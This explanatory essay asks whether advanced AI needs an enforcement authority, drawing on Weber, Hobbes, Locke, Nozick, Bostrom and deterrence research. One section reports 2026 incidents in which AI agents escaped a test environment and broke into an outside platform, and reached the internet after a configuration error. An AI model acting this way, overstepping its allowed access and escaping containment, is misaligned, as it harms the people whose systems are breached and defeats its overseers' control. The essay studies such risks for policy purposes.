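# Whether advanced AI needs an enforcement authority, and how far the comparison with police holds

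## What an enforcement authority is, and why one is debated for AI

An enforcement authority is a public body that has the power to detect, investigate, stop or punish breaches of a rule. Police forces are the best-known kind, but tax inspectorates, food safety agencies and financial regulators are also enforcement authorities. In a looser sense, so are a few international bodies that check whether governments keep their treaties. Politicians, scientists and company heads now disagree over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) needs such an authority, and whether it should be national or international. Police are the natural comparison, but they do less than people tend to assume, and how far the comparison holds depends on what they actually do.

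Making a rule and enforcing it are separate tasks. A ban on burglary has little effect on people willing to burgle unless someone can notice a break-in, find out who did it and act against them. According to the Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy's *Legitimacy*, a ruling organisation, whether a state, an international agency or a town council, normally makes itself the arbiter and enforcer of its own directives. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2010) describes authority as a right to issue commands and, possibly, to enforce them, so a body may have the right to tell others what to do without the means to make them do it, as is the case for many international organisations.

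### The parts of enforcement

In an ordinary burglary, a woman might come home in the evening, find her back door forced and her laptop gone, and call the police. She would have detected the crime without their help.

An officer photographs the door, lifts a fingerprint from the frame and asks the neighbour for the recording from his doorbell camera. A detective matches the print to a man with an earlier conviction. Investigation like this soon requires powers that ordinary people lack, such as the power to search the man's flat. In most legal systems, the detective must first persuade a judge to sign a warrant for that search.

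Officers search the flat, find the laptop and arrest him. Arrest is one way of stopping him, because it prevents him from doing whatever he had planned for that night. A patrol can also stop him earlier if it happens to meet him at the door. Stopping him does not require proof of guilt. Officers typically need reasonable grounds to suspect him, which is a much lower standard than a court requires to convict.

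The police have little part in punishing a suspect. A prosecutor decides whether to charge him, a court decides whether he did it, a judge sets the sentence, and the prison service carries it out.

The remaining part is accountability for how officials used these powers. The man's lawyer can challenge the warrant, and in some countries the judge may then refuse to hear the evidence from the search. If an officer hit him during the arrest, he can sue or go to a complaints body. Voters can remove the politicians who oversee the force.

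The police are thus one participant among several, and a call for "AI police" could mean any part of this process or all of it. The burglary was also an easy case, because the victim could see that something was missing and the culprit was one man within reach of a patrol car. With AI, the victim may not notice the harm, and there may be no single culprit within reach of the authorities.

### Kinds of enforcement body

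Bodies differ in which of these powers they hold. The table gives the typical case for four of them.

| Body | Detect | Investigate | Stop | Punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police force | Yes, largely through reports from the public | Yes, with a warrant for the most intrusive steps | Yes, by physical force if necessary | Mostly no; courts do this |
| Inspectorate | Yes, by visiting and examining records | Yes, within the places it may enter | Sometimes | Usually no; it reports to a body that can |
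| Regulator | Yes, through compulsory reports and audits | Yes; it can demand documents and answers | Yes, by suspending a licence or a product | Yes, by fines; prison requires a prosecutor and a court |
| Peace authority | Only as far as states let it look | Only as far as states cooperate | Rarely, and with means that states lend it | Rarely, through sanctions that states carry out |

An authority's name is a poor guide to its powers, so when someone proposes a new one, the list of its powers is more informative. British workplace safety inspectors can halt dangerous work on the spot with a written notice, which makes them closer to a regulator than their title suggests. The American Securities and Exchange Commission can investigate a bank and seek heavy financial penalties, but only the Department of Justice can seek a federal prison sentence for a banker.

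A peace authority is a body meant to enforce rules among states or groups that have no common police. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, does part of this work. Its inspectors can find and report a breach, but they cannot arrest anyone, and a government can expel them.

### Force, and what makes it legitimate

A police officer who breaks down a burglar's door does the same physical thing the burglar did. The usual account of the difference comes from the German sociologist Max Weber's lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919). Weber defined the state by its special means, physical force, because he thought it hopeless to define it by its aims. On his definition, a community is a state when some body within it successfully claims a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" over a particular territory.

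Under this monopoly, private people may use force only when the state allows it, and only as far as it allows. A shopkeeper, for example, may be allowed to wrestle a thief to the ground. Weber called force neither the normal nor the only means of the state. The word "successfully" means that the claim must hold in practice, so a government whose orders a local militia can ignore does not meet the definition. Each state's claim applies only within its own territory.

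"Legitimate" is the word in Weber's definition most likely to mislead, because in everyday speech it expresses approval. Weber glossed it as "considered to be legitimate", so his definition concerns what the governed believe, whether or not they are right. *Critical Responsiveness* (2025), an essay in political philosophy, distinguishes why people put up with others' power over them from whether they should. For example, most residents may accept a police force that they should not accept because it mistreats a minority. Conversely, those whose conduct a body is meant to check may all reject its right to do so, even if it is impeccably designed.

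Weber also listed three grounds on which people accept rule: tradition, a leader's charisma, and belief that the law is valid and its officials are competent. A new authority for AI would have no tradition to draw on, and few people would want one that depended on a leader's charisma. It would have to earn acceptance on legal grounds, which requires a law that the relevant parties recognise and staff who understand the technology.

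No one holds Weber's monopoly on legitimate force between states, which is why peace authorities have such limited powers. President Donald Trump told the United Nations (UN) General Assembly in September 2026 that "There is no global government," as reproduced in Tulsa Today's *President Trump At The UN* (2026). This is correct as a description. His speech also answered the separate question of whether states could still build something that does part of a global government's work.

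### Why the question became pressing in 2026

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies build these models with compute, meaning the computing power used to train or run AI models and the chips that supply it. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. For example, an agent can open an airline's site, compare fares and pay for a flight, whereas a chatbot that isn't an agent might only explain how to book one. An agent that can write and run code can also break into computers without anyone having told it to.

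AI systems reached outside computers several times in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. Anthropic reported that its systems had also reached outside computers, after a configuration error gave them internet access. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI called the July intrusion "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people could lose control of AI. It also reports that the systems were still under test and had not reached customers. This matters for the design of any authority, because a rule that takes effect when a company releases a product would not have covered them, and an officer looking for a criminal user would have found none.

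Governments drew opposite conclusions. On 21 September, leaders of twenty countries and the European Commission asked UN members to explore an international institution for AI (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The next day, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He said he would not stifle a technology he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution, and that the United States would monitor it through its Department of Justice (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). He added that the people who now warn about AI are the same people who said global warming would kill everyone within twelve years. The UN climate report he had in mind made no such claim (Associated Press in Boston 25 News, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*).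 Even if it had, his argument would bear only on the credibility of the people giving the warnings, not on the intrusions, which the companies themselves disclosed. China did not back the leaders' call either, so the two countries that lead in the technology both stayed outside it (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026).

### Three different targets

Some of this disagreement comes from people having different wrongdoers in mind. "Policing AI" can mean acting against a person, a company or a state, and one event may involve all three. Suppose a government promises other governments that it will require AI companies to take certain security measures. One company doesn't take them, and a criminal steals its frontier model. Detectives would look for the thief, a regulator would want the company's records, and the other governments would want to know whether the first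 government had kept its promise.

Misuse is harm that a person causes by using an AI system on purpose, for instance by setting an agent to break into a hospital's records. The police comparison fits well here because fraud and computer intrusion are already crimes, and there is a suspect whom a court can try. Trump's position is strongest on misuse. He argues that federal law enforcement can deal with bad actors who misuse the technology, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). The weakness of his position is timing. Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University, whose paper Biometric Update summarises, argues that the release of a sufficiently capable model changes the threat before anyone has committed an offence. When a model has serious capability for cyberattack and others are foreseeably exposed to it, he wants developers to notify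 a regulator in confidence, assess and reduce the risk, and vary who gets access. These duties would apply to the company well before any user had committed a crime.

A company can break a rule, for example by skipping a test that the law requires. It can also lose control of an AI system, meaning that the system acts outside the limits its developer or operator set, in ways they cannot readily stop. For rule-breaking, the closest existing bodies are the regulators and inspectorates that oversee airlines and banks. Inspectors can examine a company's offices and logs and question its staff, and there may be no criminal intent to prove. An AI agent cannot usefully be arrested, and a fine months later does not stop a program that is still running, so for loss of control the power to halt a system quickly probably matters more than the power to punish.

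Trump wrote on social media that his administration already had "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over companies. Roytburg reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that the government stalled the release of the company's Mythos model. A government can evidently stop a company without a dedicated AI authority. But a supply-chain designation is a defence procurement tool, not a finding that a company broke a safety rule. A company that wants to contest the judgement on safety therefore has less to challenge than the burglar's lawyer had with the warrant.

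Meanwhile, technical rules are being written before anyone has settled how to enforce them. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, launched a group on the identity of people and AI agents in July 2026, with the backing of 54 governments. The agency's security-standards group went from eight work items on agents to 25 in a year. According to Biometric Update, engineers can specify how an agent proves its identity, what records it must leave and how an operator can suspend it, but governments still have to decide who must comply, who inspects and what the penalties for failure are.

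Finally, a state can break an agreement with other states, for example by secretly training a model with more compute than a treaty allows, and no police officer can arrest a government. The nearest existing institution is a peace authority. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the body he and his co-signatories want to the IAEA. The IAEA's main work is verification, which means checking by inspection, measurement or technical means that a party keeps a rule it has accepted. The party must therefore accept a rule before anyone can verify that it complies, and when the leaders made their call, neither the United States nor China had accepted a limit on frontier models that an inspector could check.

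## The argument that rules need an enforcer

A company or government that has accepted a rule may still break it when following it becomes burdensome. The usual argument for an enforcement authority starts from this risk. Philosophers developed the argument for individual people centuries before anyone applied it to AI companies or nuclear-armed states, and some of its premises fit those newer cases better than others.

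### Life without a common power

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes asked what people would do if nobody had the power to keep them all in check. He started from the premise that people are roughly equal, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or by joining with others. Since everyone can hope to get what he wants and nobody is safe, two people who want the same field have reason to fear each other.

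Hobbes listed competition, distrust and glory as the main causes of quarrel. Distrust matters most to the argument because it can lead people who are neither greedy nor vain to fight. A farmer may want only his own field, but he knows that some people enjoy conquest, and he cannot be sure which of his neighbours do. If he waits, they may grow too strong for him, so it is reasonable for him to attack first. His neighbours can reason the same way about him.

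Hobbes called life without an enforcer a state of war even when nobody is fighting, just as bad weather means a tendency to rain over many days rather than a single shower. A farmer who expects to lose his harvest has no reason to plant, so there is no industry or trade, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short". Hobbes reminded readers who found this too dark that they locked their doors at night and their chests against their own servants, although they already had laws and armed officers to protect them.

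Promises alone do not solve the problem. People in this condition can see that peace would be better and even agree on its terms, but whoever keeps his side first has no assurance that the others will keep theirs. In Hobbes's words, "covenants, without the sword, are but words". Alliances fail too, because the allies fall out once they have beaten their common enemy. Hobbes's solution was for everyone to hand over the right of governing himself to one man or assembly, on condition that everyone else does the same. That sovereign then has enough power to frighten them all into keeping the peace.

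About forty years later, John Locke took a milder view in his *Second Treatise of Government*. He thought that a moral law binds people even without a government, and that anyone may punish those who break it. But he said that people without a government lack a settled law that everyone knows and accepts, an impartial judge, and the power to carry out judgments.

An institution can fill one of these gaps and leave the others open. A company that tests its own model and declares it safe is judging its own case, however clear the rule is. Locke worried that even honest people go too far in their own cause and are careless about other people's. An AI safety or security institute, a government body that tests AI models, can supply a more impartial judgment, but it usually has no power to compel or punish, so Locke's third gap, the lack of power to enforce, remains open.

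Locke also used the argument against absolute rulers. He observed that kings are only men and that a king who judges his own case while commanding a multitude may be worse than no government. Without a government, someone who judges wrongly at least has to answer to everyone else. Locke therefore wanted an enforcer that governs by published standing laws and leaves disputes to upright judges. His argument gives a reason to limit, from the start, the kind of powerful enforcer that Hobbes's argument supports.

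### Whether there must be one enforcer

Hobbes argued directly from the need for enforcement to a single sovereign. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), asked instead what would happen if people in Locke's state of nature bought protection from whoever sold it.

At first, he supposed, people would form groups whose members all come when any member calls for help. This would be tiresome, since everyone would always be on call and a paranoid member could summon the rest over nothing. The groups would start to investigate who is in the right, and they would hire people to do the work. Businesses would then sell protection, and several would have clients in the same town.

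Suppose one agency concludes that a man robbed its client, while the man's own agency concludes that he is innocent. Nozick thought only three outcomes worth considering:

- One agency keeps winning the fights, and the loser's clients move to it.
- Each agency wins near its own headquarters, so clients move house or change agency until each agency has its own territory.
- The agencies are evenly matched, see that endless fighting is wasteful, and agree to obey a third judge when they differ.

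In each case, almost everyone in an area ends up under one system that settles disputes and enforces rights. Nozick thought protection differs from other goods because its value depends on how strong other people's protection is. The second-best protection agency cannot protect its clients from clients of the best one, whereas the second-best baker in a town can still sell decent bread.

Essential Scholars (2023) notes that an agency can become dominant without violating anyone's rights, because its clients join voluntarily. Mises Wire explains the further step that turns the dominant agency into a state. Some independent people remain outside the agency and enforce their own rights, perhaps by unreliable methods. The agency may forbid them to use those methods on its clients, but it must compensate them with free or cheap protection. The result is close to what the Stanford Encyclopedia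 of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* calls a minimal state, which protects only life, liberty, property and contract.

A Mises Wire article objects that Nozick picked an arbitrary stopping point. His argument needs a substantial number of people to stay outside, but it is unclear why they would if the pressure to join is as strong as he claimed. If everyone joined, there would be one firm with many customers and no outsiders to compensate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick never responded to the extensive criticism of the book.

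The economist Murray Rothbard denied that a monopoly would form. According to Libertarianism.org's essay on *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he thought customers would sign up only with agencies that had already agreed with their competitors on how to settle disputes, and that honest agencies could suppress criminal ones. This is close to Nozick's case of agencies under a shared court, so part of their disagreement is over whether such a network counts as a state.

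Enforcement doesn't require a single enforcer, though it does seem to require some final way of settling disputes between enforcers. The United States has thousands of police forces, and they rarely fight over a suspect because the courts decide which one may hold him.

There is still a case for a single enforcer on some questions. In *Moral Philosophy, Obligation, and Some Concerns* (Cato Unbound, 2013), Tom G. Palmer argues that several enforcers of the same rule could sometimes create "serious chaos". He draws on Immanuel Kant, who held that people would need public law even if they were all benevolent. For example, well-meaning AI developers may disagree about how much testing is enough, and well-meaning regulators may give the same developer contradictory orders.

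### A game between two developers

A small game makes Hobbes's point about promises more exact. Suppose two developers, A and B, are each about to release a frontier model. Each can test its model carefully or cut the testing and release sooner. The payoffs below are invented, with A's listed first.

| | B is careful | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A cuts safety** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

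If B is careful, A gets 4 by cutting corners and 3 by being careful. If B cuts corners, A gets 2 by doing the same and 1 by being careful. A therefore gets 1 more by cutting corners whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both cut corners and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful. A promise to be careful doesn't change these payoffs, so each would still gain by breaking it.

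Suppose an authority imposes an expected penalty *p* for cutting, roughly the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. If B is careful, A gets 4 − *p* by cutting and 3 by being careful. If B cuts, A gets 2 − *p* by cutting and 1 by being careful. Either way, A does better by being careful only if *p* is greater than 1. With an expected penalty of 0.5, A still gains 0.5 by cutting, so an authority that weak costs money without changing A's choice.

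If the penalty is large enough, every developer follows the rule and gets 3 instead of 2. A developer can therefore sincerely ask for a rule that it would break if nobody enforced it. AI companies that call for regulation are not necessarily being hypocritical, though they may still be insincere.

Partial coverage can be worse for the company it covers than no authority. Suppose B is in another country, and only A faces an expected penalty of 1.5. A is careful and B cuts, so A gets 1 and B gets 4, whereas A would get 2 without any authority. This is probably the most serious form of the complaint that national rules give foreign rivals the lead, and it supports wider coverage as much as it supports having no rule.

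The game assumes that most of the harm from cutting falls on other people and that the developers play only once. If both developers expected cutting by both to ruin them, so that each got 0, a developer that expected its rival to cut would do better by being careful, getting 1 instead of 0. If A and B play every year and each can see what the other did, each can threaten to cut for ever after the other's first offence. A developer that cuts then gets 4 this year and 2 every year afterwards, instead of 3 every year, so it loses by cutting if it values next year's payoff at more than half of this year's. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that repeated contact of this kind helps some villages manage shared pastures and fisheries without an outside enforcer. But outsiders cannot easily see whether a company skipped a test, and a developer that expects to win the race outright may not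 care about next year.

### Bostrom's urn

The game concerns parties who respond to penalties, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered people who do not in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from a large urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck, not careful policy.

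Bostrom's main illustration is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. A government could have closed the physics departments, but some of the banned students would have guessed the reason. It could have confiscated glass and batteries, but people would have hidden some. In Bostrom's optimistic version, many cities are destroyed and the survivors live without glass or electricity, under police raids and constant surveillance, while in his pessimistic version order breaks down entirely.

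The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

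- States have limited capacity for preventive policing, which means watching and intervening before a harmful act. They cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal.
- The world has limited capacity for global governance, so it has no reliable way to solve problems between states when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have diverse motives. Many act from self-interest, and a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

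He distinguishes four types of vulnerability, which call for different responses.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What could stabilise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Easy nukes | Preventive policing, with global governance where a state refuses to do it |
| 2a | A few powerful actors gain strong reasons to do something devastating | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker | Global governance |
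| 2b | Very many actors gain from small harms that add up | Global warming several times worse than expected | Global governance, usually with ordinary enforcement |
| 0 | Careful people use a technology that has a hidden fatal flaw | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Greater caution, if everyone who has the technology exercises it |

The two-developer game belongs mostly to Type 2a. In a note, Bostrom describes a race to build superintelligent machines in which the leader must either launch its AI before it is safe or give up the lead to someone who will take greater risks. An expected penalty can change that choice. A penalty does little in a Type 1 case, because some people would go ahead even if they were certain to be caught, so an authority has to stop them beforehand.

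AI could move from Type 2a to Type 1. It is a Type 2a problem today because only a few known companies can afford to train a frontier model. If someone stole or published a model that could help an amateur cause mass death, the problem would become Type 1 within days. Watching the companies would then be too late, so the authority would have to act before the model was stolen or published.

### The panopticon and its costs

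Bostrom considers alternatives to policing and global governance and finds them limited. Halting technological development would require nearly ending invention everywhere, which he considers a catastrophe in itself. He prefers to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, but this may only buy time. Changing people's motives helps if a handful of states are the problem, but does little about the "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would destroy civilization if they could. Even if a programme halved their number, he thinks it might cut the Type 1 risk, that of mass destruction by individuals or small groups, by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether one attacker or thousands would be enough, and halving the number matters only if it is near that threshold.

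The two remaining remedies are extremely effective preventive policing inside states and global governance strong enough to make states cooperate. To show how far the policing might go, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing. If it finds something suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station watches the video and can ask the wearer for an explanation or send a drone or a police unit. The system blurs intimate body parts, and both software and people monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the other ways such a system could be used.

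Bostrom estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. For the population of 2019, that is a little over a trillion dollars a year. He suggests it could pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime, although this assumes that the system works as intended. The expense is a smaller drawback than the risks, of which Bostrom lists several: despots could use the system to prevent rebellion, an intolerant majority could impose its views on everyone, and people who know they are always being recorded might stop saying anything unusual. A world government would add a single point of failure. If people with a bad ideology took control of it, there might be no other country left to show that things could be done better, and the tyranny could last.

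Waiting until a black ball appears would avoid these drawbacks for now, but Bostrom doubts that it would work. A surveillance system would take years to build, and there might be only days of warning. He considers building one in advance and leaving it mostly switched off, but concedes that this would give a future dictator a ready-made tool. Requiring several independent parties to consent before anyone can use the system might reduce that danger, though he leaves open how likely this is to succeed.

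Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His firmer claim is that if the urn contains such a ball, a general ability to survive it requires closing both the policing gap and the governance gap. This gives a reason to strengthen both, roughly in proportion to the probability that the hypothesis is true, but he expressly declines to judge whether that reason outweighs the costs. He does not propose a global police state. The policing capacity he has in mind needs to suppress only acts that almost everyone condemns, not enforce laws in general.

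### A million independent actors

The worry about many actors rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose a million people could each cause a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that none of them does it is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

so the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is about 63%. The chance of getting through five such years is less than 1%. Hence even a population of almost entirely harmless people can be dangerous. Bostrom makes the general point that, when many actors can each do something alone, the chance that someone does it approaches certainty as their number grows.

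The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If each person's chance were one in a hundred million, the yearly risk would be about 1%. The result also depends on how many people have the capability. Cutting their number to 100,000 lowers the risk from 63% to about 10% without requiring anyone to wear a camera. Bostrom suggests something similar for biology, with a few closely monitored firms making DNA to order so that the public doesn't own the machines that make it. A rule that keeps an AI model's most dangerous abilities behind a few accountable providers would work in the same way.

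It is at least as misleading to assume that people's chances of causing a catastrophe are independent. Suppose that dangerous instructions leak, on average, in one year out of ten. In a leak year, each of a million people has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and in other years nobody can. Each person's average chance is still one in a million a year, but the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe is only about 10%. A leak year, however, would bring ten catastrophes on average. When people's chances rise and fall together, fewer years have disasters, but those years tend to have several. An authority would then do better to guard against the leak than to watch a million people separately. Copies of one AI model share risk in this way, because a fault in one copy is likely to be in all of them.

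One attack can also change the risk of others. It may raise the risk by inspiring imitators, or lower it by frightening governments into closing the route that the attacker used. The million people also differ in how much risk they pose. Universal surveillance is wasteful if most of the risk comes from a few hundred of them and investigators can tell who they are. If investigators cannot tell, the case for watching everyone is much stronger, but so is the objection that nearly all of those watched have done nothing.

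### Whether the argument extends to states

Hobbes noticed that his argument seemed to imply that kings also need a ruler above them. Kings have no common power over them, and he described them as standing like gladiators, with forts on their borders and spies among their neighbours, which by his definition is a state of war. Yet he did not ask for a world sovereign in this passage, because war between kings does not bring the same misery as war between individuals. The kings' subjects can still farm and trade under their protection.

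Hobbes's premise of equality is also weaker for states. A weak man can stab a strong man in his sleep, but a small country cannot normally destroy a large one by stealth. There are only about two hundred states, they know who their rivals are, and they deal with each other for decades, so their situation is closer to a repeated game than to a single one. Locke agreed that independent rulers live without a common government, but observed that people in that condition can still make agreements.

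Nuclear weapons weaken Hobbes's reassurance, because a war between governments could now kill most of the subjects those governments protect. In Bostrom's "safe first strike" case, technology lets either side destroy the other without suffering retaliation, so each has the farmer's reason to attack first. This danger fell in the 1960s largely because of submarines, which an attacker could not find and destroy in one blow. The superpowers protected themselves by building weapons that made a first strike pointless, without relying on a peace authority.

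Bostrom draws a less comfortable lesson from the same period, in which both sides accepted that the danger was real but still built up a peak of about 70,000 warheads and later achieved only limited disarmament. Scholars disagree about how lucky the world was. Bostrom cites one estimate that puts the chance of having avoided nuclear war below 50%, while scholars such as Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think war was always very unlikely. He also mentions the Montreal Protocol, through which states successfully dealt with damage to the ozone layer without a world government.

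The case for an enforcer between states is strongest where a technology makes sudden, decisive attack possible, or where one state's negligence can kill people everywhere. Hobbes's argument would apply to states almost as well as to individuals if advanced AI let one country disable another's defences overnight, but it would be much weaker if AI mainly made one country richer.

### How much coercion the argument justifies

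Even a sound argument for an enforcer may justify less than the enforcer's supporters want. In an essay for Cato Unbound (2013) about his book *The Problem of Political Authority*, the philosopher Michael Huemer imagines a man who demands money from his neighbours for a charity and locks up those who refuse. Almost everyone thinks the man is wrong, even people who think the neighbours ought to give. Huemer asks why a government may do the same things.

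Huemer rejects the usual arguments for the state's authority. He never signed a social contract, and living in a country amounts to consent only if the state already has the right to exclude people from it. Nor does a majority vote give the state authority, since five friends may not rob a sixth merely because they outvote him. Huemer accepts Hobbes's point that coercion is sometimes necessary to prevent a disaster, but he thinks this justifies only the minimum coercion needed. In his book, a passenger in a sinking lifeboat forces the others at gunpoint to bail out water. He may do that if there is no other way to save the boat, but he may not also tell them what to eat.

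Huemer's principle is a useful test for an AI authority. Suppose inspectors enter a data centre to stop a training run that could probably cause mass death. The principle would permit this if nothing gentler would work, because a private person would be allowed to do the same. It would not permit the inspectors to use what they found there to pursue tax fraud or political dissent. It also does not support requirements that are merely beneficial, including many ordinary safety rules.

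Huemer would go further and replace the police with competing protection agencies, hired by individuals or property owners, and the courts with private arbitrators. He expects the agencies to avoid violence because it is expensive, and to drop clients who start fights. That may be a reasonable hope for ordinary disputes, but it is hard to see how it would work in a Type 1 case, where the attacker does not care about losing his protection and most of the victims have never had a contract with his agency.

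One contributor to Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Symposium on Huemer's Problem of Political Authority* (2013) largely agreed with Huemer that modern states coerce people for reasons nobody would accept from a private agent, but thought his preoccupation with coercion made him overlook other aspects of the state. According to Cato Unbound's summary of the debate, Palmer replied that coordination may sometimes require a monopoly, because a rule can coordinate people only if nearly everyone knows and follows it. This argument partly applies to AI, since developers need to know which tests count, but it supports a common standard more clearly than it supports a body with power to imprison people.

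### Objections to Bostrom

In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is making the world increasingly vulnerable to cases like easy nukes, and warned of the drawbacks of relying too much on governance. A single black ball would be enough for Bostrom's argument, even without a steady trend. But Hanson's doubt still matters, because the strength of Bostrom's case for more policing depends on how probable such a ball is, which he does not estimate.

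Other disagreements concern what Bostrom said. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that people often misread Bostrom. According to the commenter, he calls mass surveillance necessary only if there is a biological technology with which one malicious person could kill billions. This defence is partly right but too generous, because Bostrom also writes that a general capacity to deal with easy mass destruction would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". He leaves open whether that capacity would justify so much surveillance.

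The urn metaphor may also mislead by suggesting that inventors draw blindly, when researchers often have some idea of what a line of work could produce. Bostrom acknowledges this and proposes giving the balls different textures that hint at their colour. The better these clues are, the more an authority can do by inspecting a few laboratories, and the less it needs to watch everyone else. He recommends starting with such partial measures, including background checks for laboratory staff and better tracking of equipment, but warns that they cover only some of the dangers and may not last.

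Protective technology matters just as much. Bostrom argues that a vulnerability closes when people can affordably prevent the damage, as a vaccine might for an engineered virus. Such a defence reduces the need for surveillance if it can be ready in time. Otherwise, as he thinks may be true of nuclear explosions, someone has to stop the attack before it happens.

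## Deterrence: what police and penalties change

In the game between two developers, both became careful once the expected penalty for cutting safety was large enough. An authority can raise the expected penalty by catching more offenders or by giving heavier punishments to those it catches. Heavier punishment usually costs less to introduce, but studies of crime suggest it deters less.

### Becker's model

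The standard account of deterrence is the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted 1974). Becker assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to get more from it than from using their time and money in other ways. On this view, criminals have much the same motives as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain and lose.

Let *g* be the gain from an offence, *p* the probability of conviction and *f* the punishment, expressed in money. In the simplest case the offender keeps the gain whatever happens and cares only about the average result. He then expects to make *g* − *pf*, so the threat deters him if

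*pf* > *g*

If a passenger saves £3 by travelling without a ticket and the fine is £60, inspectors have to catch him on more than one trip in twenty for him to lose money on average.

The same expected penalty can come from very different policies. A one-in-two chance of a £100 fine costs an offender £50 on average, and so does a one-in-a-hundred chance of a £5,000 fine. Becker observed that catching and convicting people takes up the time of police, judges and juries, so if offenders cared only about the average, the cheapest policy would be to catch almost nobody and punish those few very severely. He thought this helped explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished convicts severely while catching rather few offenders. But he mentioned that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very harsh.

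A fine moves money from the offender to other people, so society loses almost nothing beyond the cost of collecting it. Prison takes away the prisoner's earnings and freedom, and the public also has to pay for guards and buildings. This difference is a good reason to fine companies, as long as they can pay.

Becker also tried to explain the common opinion among judges that the chance of punishment matters more than its size. In his model, this is true only of offenders who like risk. A driver who likes risk would rather face the one-in-a-hundred chance of losing £5,000, so frequent small fines deter him better. Becker cited studies of American states in which the chance of conviction seemed to have the larger effect, and concluded that offenders probably like risk.

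### Certainty against severity

That conclusion rests on weak data. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviews half a century of research and finds that studies from the 1960s and 1970s comparing states could not separate the effect of punishment on crime from the effect of crime on punishment. He still agrees with the judges, but narrows their principle. He finds good evidence that people respond to the chance of being caught, but very little about how they respond to changes in the later steps of charge, conviction and sentence.

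He found five studies of imprisonment most persuasive. Two of them examined what happens at the birthday, often the eighteenth, when adult courts take over from juvenile ones and punishment becomes more likely and more severe. In Florida, David Lee and Justin McCrary looked for a sudden fall in offending at that age, but any drop was too small to distinguish from zero. Randi Hjalmarsson found that young men did notice the change. On average, they raised their estimate of the chance of jail for stealing a car by 5.2 percentage points, but she found no convincing evidence that they then committed fewer crimes.

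Longer sentences for adults had mixed results. In Richmond, Virginia, federal prosecutors took over gun cases to obtain much heavier sentences than state law provided, and Steven Raphael and Jens Ludwig found no deterrent effect. California's "three strikes" law seemed to deter some people. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared people who had two convictions for serious "strike" offences with similar people whose second trial had ended in conviction for a lesser offence. Those who faced 25 years or more for their next strike had arrest rates about 20% lower. However, keeping people in prison for that long probably cost far more than the crimes it prevented would have.

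The fifth study was a randomised trial of ways to collect unpaid court fines. Many people paid when they expected to be jailed almost immediately if they didn't, even for a short time. Nagin takes this to mean that punishment has diminishing returns: a short spell in jail deters much better than none, but adding years to an already long sentence achieves little. Certainty alone would not have worked in the trial, because people don't mind a trivial penalty even when it is certain.

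This pattern can arise even if offenders don't enjoy risk. A person who is arrested can lose his job and his family's respect before any court sentences him, and these losses depend much more on being caught than on the length of the sentence. The speed of punishment may matter too. Tyler (2024) ranks it second, after likelihood and before severity, although Nagin says researchers have studied it far less and that even its theoretical effect is ambiguous.

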